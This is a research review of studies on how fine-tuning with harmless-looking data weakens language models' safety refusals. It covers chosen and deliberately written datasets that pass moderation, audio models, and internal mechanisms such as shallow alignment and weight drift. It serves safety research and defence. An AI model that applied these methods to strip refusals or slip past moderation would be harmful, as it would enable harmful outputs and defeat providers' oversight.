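On Llama 3.1 8B, the selected examples did more damage than ordinary ones in all three tests. But the effect was small compared with the original result, in which He and colleagues' best Alpaca selection had a mean score of 4.0 on AdvBench, though a different judge scored those responses. With a mean of 1.59, at most about 15% of the responses could have scored 5. On the other two models, the top hundred examples hardly differed from ordinary Alpaca, and on one test they did slightly less damage.

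Newer models may still have a dangerous subset despite this result. Wang and colleagues generated their own data separately for each model, but they don't say that they reselected the top hundred examples. If they used the original selection, the rerun tested whether examples chosen for Llama 2 still work on later models. That is useful for assessing the risk from a customer who downloads an old list, but it doesn't show what a fresh selection would do.

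The training method differed too, as He and colleagues changed all of the model's weights while Wang and colleagues used LoRA. This could matter a lot, since Guo and colleagues found that a hundred random Alpaca examples weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues used it to train their three models on openly harmful data, every model's AdvBench score rose above 4.5, so LoRA could remove their refusals.

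Two other results suggest that new rankings still work on newer models. Using their own ranking, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the top thousand examples weakened refusals, while training on the bottom thousand made models safer. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-ranked fifth of Tulu 3 and found that Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak. Neither result shows that a hundred examples would be enough.

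Guo and colleagues question whether selection is needed at all. They ranked harmless examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with the model's safety, then trained separately on the top hundred, the bottom hundred and a random hundred. All three sets did comparable damage. They conclude that strongly conflicting examples are sufficient to break a model's refusals but not necessary.

This can be reconciled with He and colleagues' results. In Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, which may have used too large a step size, random examples already removed most of the refusals, so selected examples could remove few more. In He and colleagues' runs, random examples removed few. Selection probably matters most when training is gentle enough that ordinary data does little harm. A provider that controls the training settings can therefore limit accidental damage, but it can't assume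 that the same settings will protect against a dataset selected to weaken refusals.

### Selecting recordings for audio models

The largest recent effect comes from models that answer spoken questions. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three such models on harmless recordings of factual questions. They selected the recordings closest to a set of harmful requests, measuring closeness by the meaning of the words, the sound of the voice, a mixture of both, or the model's own audio encoder (the part that turns sound into numbers). A classifier then judged the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice.

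The table shows the ASR for a random quarter of the recordings and for the closest quarter. For each model, it uses the measure of closeness that led to the most damage on AdvBench.

| Model and measure | AdvBench: before | AdvBench: random | AdvBench: closest | SafetyBench: before | SafetyBench: random | SafetyBench: closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, meaning | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 14.16% | 12.78% | 26.30% |
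| Audio Flamingo 3, mixture | 7.69% | 13.85% | 21.35% | 11.71% | 19.60% | 19.49% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, own encoder | 0.19% | 5.19% | 30.09% | 3.41% | 19.28% | 24.92% |

The 87.12% result is an outlier. The same Kimi-Audio model reached only 26.30% on SafetyBench, a broader set of 939 harmful requests. For Audio Flamingo 3, the selected recordings did no more damage than random ones on that test. The table also makes selection look somewhat more effective than it is, because it compares the best of several measures with a single random baseline.

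Kimi-Audio's results were erratic even without selection. Random samples of a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recordings gave ASRs of 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69% on AdvBench. When Roh and colleagues added background noise to the closest quarter, leaving the words unchanged, the ASR after training fell from 87.12% to 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise. Because noise can nearly eliminate the effect, the 87.12% result is poor evidence of how much damage another selection would do, though it is real evidence that a dangerous selection exists.

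The most damaging recordings for Kimi-Audio were those closest in meaning to harmful requests, while for Qwen2.5-Omni they were those closest in sound. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on the recordings closest in sound gave an attack success rate of 23.46%, compared with 9.42% for those closest in meaning. A screen that reads only transcripts could therefore miss the recordings that do the most damage to that model. The result for sound may not carry over to real voices, because a single text-to-speech engine produced all the harmful requests. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that closeness in sound may partly reflect similarity to that engine.

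The weakened models were still fairly capable. Another version of Kimi-Audio, trained on selected multiple-choice questions, had an attack success rate of 65.58% on AdvBench, but its accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell only from 63.7% to 58.4%. A customer could easily accept that loss or fail to notice it.

The damage also depended on the type of training data. Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on recordings whose target answers included written reasoning. Even with the closest recordings, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose by less than one percentage point. They report that the models sometimes began to comply with a harmful request and then corrected themselves while reasoning.

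Selecting the recordings farthest from the harmful requests worked as a defence for some models. After training on the quarter of recordings farthest in meaning, Kimi-Audio had an attack success rate of 3.27% on AdvBench, slightly lower than before training. Audio Flamingo 3 also became safer, whichever measure and amount of data Roh and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-Omni still refused fewer harmful requests in most cases. Its attack success rate before training was close to zero, and Roh and colleagues suggest that almost any training would have raised it. Two of the model's SafetyBench figures repeat its AdvBench figures to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

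A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests worked more consistently. When the researchers added it to one badly weakened version of each model, without further training, the ASR fell to 0.58% or less on AdvBench and to between 0.43% and 5.92% on SafetyBench. This takes little effort and needs no access to the training data, but it protects users only while the prompt stays in place, and the customer who deploys the model often writes that prompt.

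## Can harmless data be written so that training on it weakens refusals?

Harmless data can be written so that training on it weakens refusals, at least in three small open models. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on a thousand harmless examples written for this purpose. The models' harmfulness scores on AdvBench were then roughly halfway, or somewhat less than halfway, from the scores of models trained on ordinary data to those of models trained on openly harmful data. An earlier study by He and colleagues had searched existing datasets for damaging examples, whereas Wang and colleagues started from a hypothesis about what makes a harmless example damaging. That hypothesis also raises a concern about customers who mean no harm.

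### From refusing to answering

Suppose an aligned model tends to refuse a harmless request, perhaps because it sounds like a harmful one, and a customer trains the model on a good answer to it. The text is harmless, but to learn it the model has to change from refusing to answering, just as it would with openly harmful training data. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model may generalize this change and become less inclined to refuse any request, including harmful ones. They call this safety offset learning.

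They propose two conditions for the training to weaken refusals beyond the training examples. First, the model's initial response must differ greatly from the target answer. If the model would have answered anyway, training on the answer does little to weaken its refusals. Second, the data must not contain a surface cue that lets the model learn a narrow exception, in which it answers requests with that cue and still refuses the rest.

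To test the conditions separately, Wang and colleagues made nine datasets of harmless instructions with cues that made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to refuse, and kept the original helpful answers. Two of the datasets had the same cues and answers, and before training the model refused 91% of the instructions in one and 94% in the other. After training, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 69% for the first dataset and 5% for the second, which was the only one of the two that offered a shortcut.

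The other seven datasets fit the same pattern. When a shortcut was available, the ASR stayed between 5% and 17%, even if the model had initially refused every instruction. Without a shortcut, the ASR rose with the initial refusal rate. It was 11% at an initial refusal rate of 33%, 32% at 43%, and 69% at 91%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Cao and colleagues repeated their own runs with different random seeds and found that harmful compliance for the same model and dataset varied by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Variation that large could explain the difference between 11% and 32%, but not the one between 69% and 5%. The ASR is also a keyword count, so 69% is not the share of harmful answers.

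Wang and colleagues inferred that the model uses a shortcut. They built one into some of the datasets and saw the result they expected, but they did not observe the model using it. They also can't tell in advance whether a given dataset contains a shortcut. One statistical measure they considered gave the same result for every dataset with cues, whether or not training on it did any damage. A provider therefore can't yet use the second condition to screen a customer's file.

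### How much damage the written data did

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a separate dataset for each model to meet both conditions. Both the instructions and the answers are harmless, and Llama Guard flagged none of the examples. Other researchers have instead disguised harmful content so that it passes moderation. The table shows the mean harmfulness scores on AdvBench after the same amount of training.

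| Model | Ordinary data | Written data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were similar. Across the three models and three tests, the written data produced 30% to 62% of the increase that openly harmful data produced. The mean score was 2.82, so fewer than half of the responses could have scored 5, although 94% contained no refusal phrase.

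The hand-written data that Qi and colleagues used to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals had little effect on these three models, which scored only 1.00 to 1.26 on AdvBench after training on it. Rewording alone doesn't explain the new result. In a longer run on Llama 3.2 3B, the data behind that result gave a score of 2.47, while instructions reworded without aiming at refusals gave 1.27. Two other attempts to create a gap gave 1.24 and 1.55. Wang and colleagues don't know whether those attempts created too small a gap or whether what the model learned didn't generalize.

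Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2% of the written instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. Before training, it refused only 2% of the hundred Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method ranks highest, so the hypothesis probably can't explain much of the damage from lists and mathematics problems. However, He and colleagues used an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which may have refused more of those examples.

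In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the gap more directly. They took a hundred harmless examples and made four versions of each instruction, each of which the model was more likely to refuse than the last. They kept the answers and the amount of training the same.

| Instructions refused before training | AdvBench harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
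| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original instructions gave a score of 1.00. The scores increase in the order the hypothesis predicts, but unevenly, with over half of the increase between the first two levels. With one run per level, the difference between 1.62 and 1.72 may be due to chance.

### Mixing in ordinary data

A customer's file will often mix ordinary data with data written to weaken refusals, so it matters how much written data it takes to do damage. In one of two tests on Llama 3.2 3B, Wang and colleagues kept the file at 1,000 examples and replaced some of the ordinary Alpaca data with written data. With 10% written data, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 11% and the harmfulness score was 1.33. With 70%, they were 30% and 1.48. Most of the damage came above that level, with an ASR of 72% at 90% written data and 94% at 100%.

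They then kept all 1,000 written examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, either summaries of dialogues or GSM8K mathematics problems. This helped much less. The ASR was at least 79% in seven of the eight mixtures and 56% in the other, which had 2,000 mathematics problems. The harmfulness scores ranged from 1.53 to 2.43 and didn't fall steadily as the amount of ordinary data grew, which suggests that chance played a large part.

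When half the examples in a file were written to weaken refusals and the other half were ordinary data, the ASR was 15% in the first experiment and 81% to 86% in the second. This may be because the second file had twice as many written examples. Another possible reason is that general instructions from the same source as the written examples counteract them better than data for one narrow task, which the model can easily tell apart from them. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but they show that a provider can't judge the risk from the share of suspicious examples alone.

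### What remains uncertain about the hypothesis

The trained model could still respond to ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 that were not in the training data, and it refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% before training. All 200 responses were different. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the answers, so the model may have become less useful in other ways.

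They believe the damage comes from the change from refusing to answering, and they tried to test whether the unusual instructions cause it instead. They kept the instructions but replaced the answers with refusals. If their hypothesis is right, a model trained on this data should still refuse.

The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the model could no longer tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. After training on one fixed refusal, it refused all 200 ordinary instructions. With 154 different refusals in the training data, it still refused 66.5%. The low attack success rate is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues consider the question unresolved. A better test would need refusals as varied as the original answers.

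Work on other traits gives some independent support for both conditions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted trait. The model then shows more of the trait before it learns from the example, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. It may also learn to show the trait only when a similar instruction is present. The first effect resembles a small gap and the second a shortcut. However, the traits included writing in Spanish and in capital letters, and refusals may behave differently.

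### Could an honest customer do the same damage?

A customer might well have a good reason to train refusals away. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to break into). The models refused requests that mentioned authorization or a defensive role more often than the others (21.8% compared with 11.6%).

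A security company with this problem could collect the requests that the model refused, write good answers and upload the pairs. A hospital could do the same with questions about overdoses. Such a file would seem to meet the first condition, since the model initially refuses nearly all of the instructions. It is less clear whether it would meet the second. If every request concerns network security, the topic may act as a shortcut, and the model may learn to answer security questions without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Even that could be a problem, because some requests about network security are harmful. This is all inference from Wang and colleagues' results, and they didn't test such a customer.

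Research on over-refusal gives some reason to expect the lesson to spread. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied what happens when developers teach a model to refuse. They describe how training on a response $y$ to one request $x$ affects another request $x'$:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The left side is the change in the probability that the model gives the same response to $x'$. $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights. Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was particularly high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, and that it changed little during ordinary safety training. As a result, the model's refusals of both kinds of request rose together.

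*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a similar explanation in terms of language, in which a model learns to refuse in response to cues in harmful training requests, some of which are harmless and also occur in innocent requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the gradients of over-refused requests resemble those of harmful requests much more than the gradients of ordinary requests do.

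The link between safety and over-refusal doesn't seem to depend on refusals in the training data. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), both rose together even though no training example contained a refusal. But all of this work concerns refusals spreading to harmless requests. Answers may plausibly spread to harmful requests in the same way, but that is a further inference.

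### Tests of training against over-refusal

The direct evidence is more reassuring. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Chen and colleagues both present special methods for reducing over-refusal and compare them with plain supervised fine-tuning, the baseline closest to what a customer would do. Each group started from already aligned models and included a hundred over-refused requests, with suitable answers, in a larger training set.

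| Experiment and model | Over-refused requests answered, before | After | Harmful requests handled safely, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.5% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Dabas and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 71.8% | 72.5% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5% | 66.0% | 96% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0% | 59.0% | 96% | 97% |
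| Chen and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 90% | 96% |

Dabas and colleagues report over-refusal averaged over five tests, while the figures from Chen and colleagues come from one difficult test. The two groups also used different sets of harmful requests. Still, all three Llama runs greatly reduced over-refusal with almost no loss of safety. The Gemma runs provide little evidence about the trade-off, because over-refusal hardly fell or even increased.

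But both training sets also contained harmful requests with safe responses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, these made up 200 of the 500 examples. The model was therefore trained to refuse harmful requests while it learned to answer harmless ones. A customer who uploads only corrected over-refusals would not include that training. Lu and colleagues also saw little loss of safety when they added over-refused requests to training, but their data included a thousand harmful requests with safe responses, and they started from models without safety training.

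Dabas and colleagues correct a model by pushing its internal activity away from refusal for harmless requests and towards refusal for harmful ones. Strengthening this correction quickly made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe, even though the training still included harmful requests.

The wording of the answers may matter as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, paired harmless requests that sound alarming with answers that explain which interpretation is safe, help with that one and warn about the other. They mixed 1,300 of these examples into 12,000 general ones. When the general examples were reasoning problems, a Llama 3 8B model trained on them alone handled only 17.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench safely. Adding the *FalseReject* examples raised this to 100%, and the model also answered nearly all of the harmless requests that models often refuse.

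Training on harmless requests that sound harmful can make a model safer if the answers explain where the limits are. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from models that had no safety training, so we can't infer from their result what would happen to an aligned model, especially if the customer's answers gave the requested information without explaining the limits.

Evidence from medicine and security doesn't settle the question either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical questions, weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B. That is a warning for medical customers, but MedQA does not consist of requests the model had refused. Cao and colleagues found that training on data for a single narrow task mostly left harmful compliance within a few points of its original level. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on security data became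 easier to attack, for example through instructions hidden in their input, but that data deliberately imitates malicious material, so it doesn't count as harmless.

Medical customers may also need a model to refuse some kinds of request more often and others less often. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) shows that four general models tended to comply with a sample request its authors rated as dangerous in healthcare. A developer who tested only for over-refusal would miss this compliance.

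None of these experiments trains an aligned model only on real over-refused requests with ordinary helpful answers and then tests it on harmful requests, so accidental damage of this kind is plausible but unproven. The risk is probably lower for a customer who adds a few corrections to a large general dataset than for one whose whole file consists of corrections, because small shares of written data did little damage in Wang and colleagues' first mixing experiment.

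Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data seems a sensible precaution. Guan and colleagues found that explicit refusals reduced the damage from their selected examples. But customers may struggle to add these pairs themselves, because a moderation check that evaluates each request on its own could reject the file for containing harmful requests. The provider could instead add the pairs after the check.

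## What changes inside the model?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations of why training on harmless data changes a model's answers to harmful requests. The first is that safety training mostly shapes the opening words of a response, which further training easily overwrites. The second is that the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but is more likely to comply with them. The third is that the weights gradually drift towards those of a model trained on harmful data. These explanations are compatible, since a drift in the weights could make the model more likely to comply, and this change could appear first in the opening words.

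Much of the evidence is correlational. Researchers measure something inside the model before and after fine-tuning and find that it changes along with the refusals. But training changes many things at once, so this can't show that the internal change caused the model to refuse less. Interventions, in which researchers alter one part of the model, its output, or its training and check whether the refusals change, give stronger evidence.

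### The opening words of a response

Aligned models often begin their refusals in the same way. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly teaches such openings. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

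$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \, \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Safety training can make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the first factor. The model then rarely starts a harmful answer, but it hasn't learned to stop once it has started one.

To test this, they compared the aligned model's next-token probabilities with those of the original pretrained model along the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more in the first few tokens than later. They also wrote the start of the answer themselves. The pretrained Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned model gave harmful answers to 42.1% when its answer had to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful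 answer.

These tests show that the opening strongly affects the rest of a response, but not why harmless training would change the opening. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because aligned models also learn stock openings for ordinary answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many training datasets start directly with the answer. The model assigns these first tokens very low probability, so they produce large gradients, and the resulting changes may also disrupt the openings of refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps. After more than 600 steps, it was only slightly higher, at 25.5%.

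They then tried to protect the opening by penalizing changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. Their main method combined this penalty with smaller training steps at the start of training. They also tested each part separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the ASRs below.

| Training method | Dialogue summaries | Database queries | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
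| Gentle start only | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| Protected opening only | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Both | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals through a response's opening words is much weaker for harmless data than for openly harmful data. With openly harmful data, protecting those words made a large difference, and small early training steps alone made none. With both harmless datasets, small early steps alone prevented nearly all of the damage. Protecting the opening words of the dialogue summaries had almost no effect by itself. Large early steps clearly contributed to the loss of refusals, but the damage may not have come through the opening words.

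In another experiment, the researchers gave the aligned model extra training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, this model's attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the extra training. We would expect this if safety training that reaches further into the response is harder to undo. But the model had also seen more refusals, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

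*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the focus on early tokens to the training signal, which is strong at the start of a response and weakens later. But the focus isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training done in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training, averaged over three models. Other researchers have looked for important words instead of positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a search for the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained Qwen model and its pretrained version on harmful questions.

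Zhang and colleagues object that the signals responsible for the damage often come later in the response. They compared their own ranking of training examples, which uses the whole response, with a gradient ranking that uses only the first ten tokens. They trained Llama 3.1 on the top thousand Alpaca examples from each. On DirectHarm4, the ten-token ranking gave an attack success rate of 28.50%, barely above the 26.25% for random examples, while their own gave 47.00%. But with Dolly, the ten-token ranking reached 75.75%, compared with 84.75% for theirs and 21.50% for random examples, so the first ten tokens must carry much of the signal there. The rankings also differ in other ways, including that one uses gradients and the other uses internal activity, so a fairer test would change only the number of tokens.

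A model's internal activity can still carry information about harm when the model is partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted responses by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn, then measured the model's internal activity at that marker. The further the response had progressed, the more clearly this activity separated harmful from harmless content.

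### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

In these experiments, recognizing harm means only that a model's internal activity differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests, regardless of how the model responds. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate this recognition from the model's readiness to comply, mainly in Llama 3 8B.

They defined a direction for each. For recognition, they took the model's average activity at the end of harmless prompts and subtracted its average activity at the end of harmful ones. For readiness to comply, they paired each of 100 harmful prompts with a harmful answer and a refusal, and calculated the compliance direction at layer $l$:

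$$v_l = \bar{a}_l^{\,\text{answers}} - \bar{a}_l^{\,\text{refusals}}$$

Here each $\bar{a}_l$ is the activity at layer $l$, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over all the harmful answers or all the refusals. Projecting the model's activity onto one of these directions gives a number for how far the activity points in that direction.

Zhang and colleagues checked the directions on harmful and harmless requests, using both answers and refusals for each kind. The recognition score separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and the compliance score separated the answers from the refusals. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that they capture different things. But the researchers supplied the responses, so the compliance score may partly reflect their wording rather than the model's own tendency to answer or refuse.

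They then compared the model's scores on DirectHarm4 before and after harmless fine-tuning. The compliance score rose considerably. The recognition score moved slightly in the harmless direction, so the model might have begun to treat harmful requests as harmless. To check, they reduced the model's activity to two dimensions and plotted it, and the harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups. This suggests that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but the evidence is visual and comes mostly from one model.

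### Reading harmfulness in 138 fine-tuned models

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues published a much larger test. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on up to five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, a set of coding instructions, GSM8K and the medical questions in MedQA. Including repeated runs, they trained 120 models with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning. In 84 of these 138 models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

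Before fine-tuning, researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. This tests whether the original way of reading the information still works, since a new probe trained for each model could have succeeded by finding the information somewhere else.

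They read the activity at two points. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last token of the chat template, the standard text that follows the request and hands the turn to the model. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second point. To measure how well a probe separated the requests, they used

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

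where the two $\mu$ are the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains.

At the end of the request, the separation was almost unchanged in every model. The probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The difference between the models that lost refusals and those that kept them appeared just before the answer. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

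| Probe | End of request: weakened | End of request: kept | Before answer: weakened | Before answer: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, for harm | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Retrained, for harm | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

After fine-tuning, the internal representations of harmful requests, measured just before the answer, had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had stayed where they were. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the answered requests had a median position of 0.39 and the refused ones 0.62. Measured at the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

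For each of the eight original models, every fine-tuned version that had lost refusals kept less of the separation before the answer than every version that had not. This was true even for GSM8K, the main exception among the datasets, which weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B and left that model with the least separation of any LoRA run. But the values aren't comparable across models. Some Gemma models kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of the separation with little loss of refusals, whereas the Qwen3 32B models that lost refusals kept 0.57 to 0.76.

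In the table's other rows, a retrained probe recovered some of the lost separation, so part of the information had moved rather than disappeared. The probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also got worse at the point before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that point in general. But the harm probe declined much more than the length probe when refusals weakened, and less when they didn't.

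The probes' near-perfect results at the end of the request are partly due to the choice of test requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could tell them apart by style. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. The models that had lost refusals kept 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, so recognition survived fairly well on these requests, though less well than on the first set.

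It is also unclear what the reading before the answer measures. In the original models, the probe at that point flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to sound harmful, compared with 1% to 6% at the end of the request. The reading therefore seems to reflect an inclination to refuse more than a judgment about harm. If so, it isn't surprising that the reading falls when a model stops refusing. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either reading, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

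Openly harmful training seems to change similar signals. In *RefusalGuard*, training Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples weakened the internal activity associated with refusal and shifted its direction. The attack success rate rose alongside these changes, but this is also a correlation.

### From recognition to refusal

If the model still recognizes harm, it may be failing to turn that recognition into a refusal. Guo and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that safety training links the model's existing representations of harm to refusals. They call this link safety routing and argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it in the last layers.

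Researchers converted the model's internal activity after each layer into scores for possible first words of its response, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the highest compliance-word score from the highest refusal-word score to get a refusal margin. In an aligned Llama 3.1 model, the margin became positive in the late layers. After full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

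To test for a causal effect, researchers ran the same harmful prompt through both models, replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the aligned model's, and let the computation continue. Replacing the activity after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying the fine-tuned model's activity into the aligned model made the aligned model's margin negative.

This is a real intervention, but the result for the final layer doesn't show that the problem began there. Very little computation remains after that layer, so copying its activity necessarily comes close to determining the scores for the first word. Replacing earlier layers gives better evidence of where the models diverge. Those replacements had smaller effects, which increased with depth. That pattern is consistent with both a change that builds up over many layers and one concentrated at the end.

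Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how much a small change in the weights can disrupt refusals. If $\Delta\theta$ is a small change to the aligned model's weights, the resulting change in its refusal behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \Delta\theta^{\top} F \, \Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the behaviour is in each direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $F$, the sensitivity in the worst direction. In one part of the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task.

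They interpret this increase in sharpness as a sign that the link to refusals had become fragile. The increase could also be a result of the lost refusals, because they estimated $F$ from the gradients of refusal responses, which tend to grow when a model becomes less likely to refuse. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model's sharpness was about a hundred times lower across most layers than that of the model they started from, so high initial sharpness can't explain why its refusals were so easy to remove.

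Two further interventions suggest that the damage is easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, training on just ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0%. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 59.60% to 2.12% in one model and from 85.70% to 34.85% in another, without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the representations needed for safety were still there.

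The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. An apologetic opening also made Qi and colleagues' pretrained models much safer, although those models had no safety training to lose. An ASR of 0% doesn't show whether a model still answers harmless requests, so the recovery from ten examples could partly be a general habit of refusing. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned model also fell from 63.08% to 47.20% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so its internal changes may differ from those in a model that a customer would want to keep.

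### Gradual drift of the weights

The studies above mostly compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the weights throughout training to find out whether harmless data moves a model in the same direction as harmful data. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Safety Offset Learning*.)

To find that direction, they trained a copy of the aligned model on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights $\theta_0$ from the new ones. They called the result a danger direction, $V_{\text{danger}}$, and made one from each of two harmful datasets. They also made a safety direction by giving another copy further safety training. During harmless fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$ had moved along each direction:

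$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0, \; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Dividing $V$ by its length leaves only its direction. The inner product then measures how far the weights have moved in that direction, ignoring any movement at right angles to it. A projection of 6 along a danger direction means the weights have moved 6 units towards the harmful model, though they may have moved much further in other directions.

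In May 2026, researchers reported results for Qwen3 8B, which they had fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples. A separate model rated its answers, giving safer ones higher scores. Early in training, the projection onto the danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The projection then rose more slowly, while the score dropped below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so fine-tuning had not simply reversed the model's safety training.

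Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can tolerate some drift but loses its safety rapidly once it leaves a safe region. If so, a provider that tests a model early in training could see a good safety score shortly before the score collapses. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B lost safety more evenly when they trained it on Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved along the danger directions as the safety score fell.

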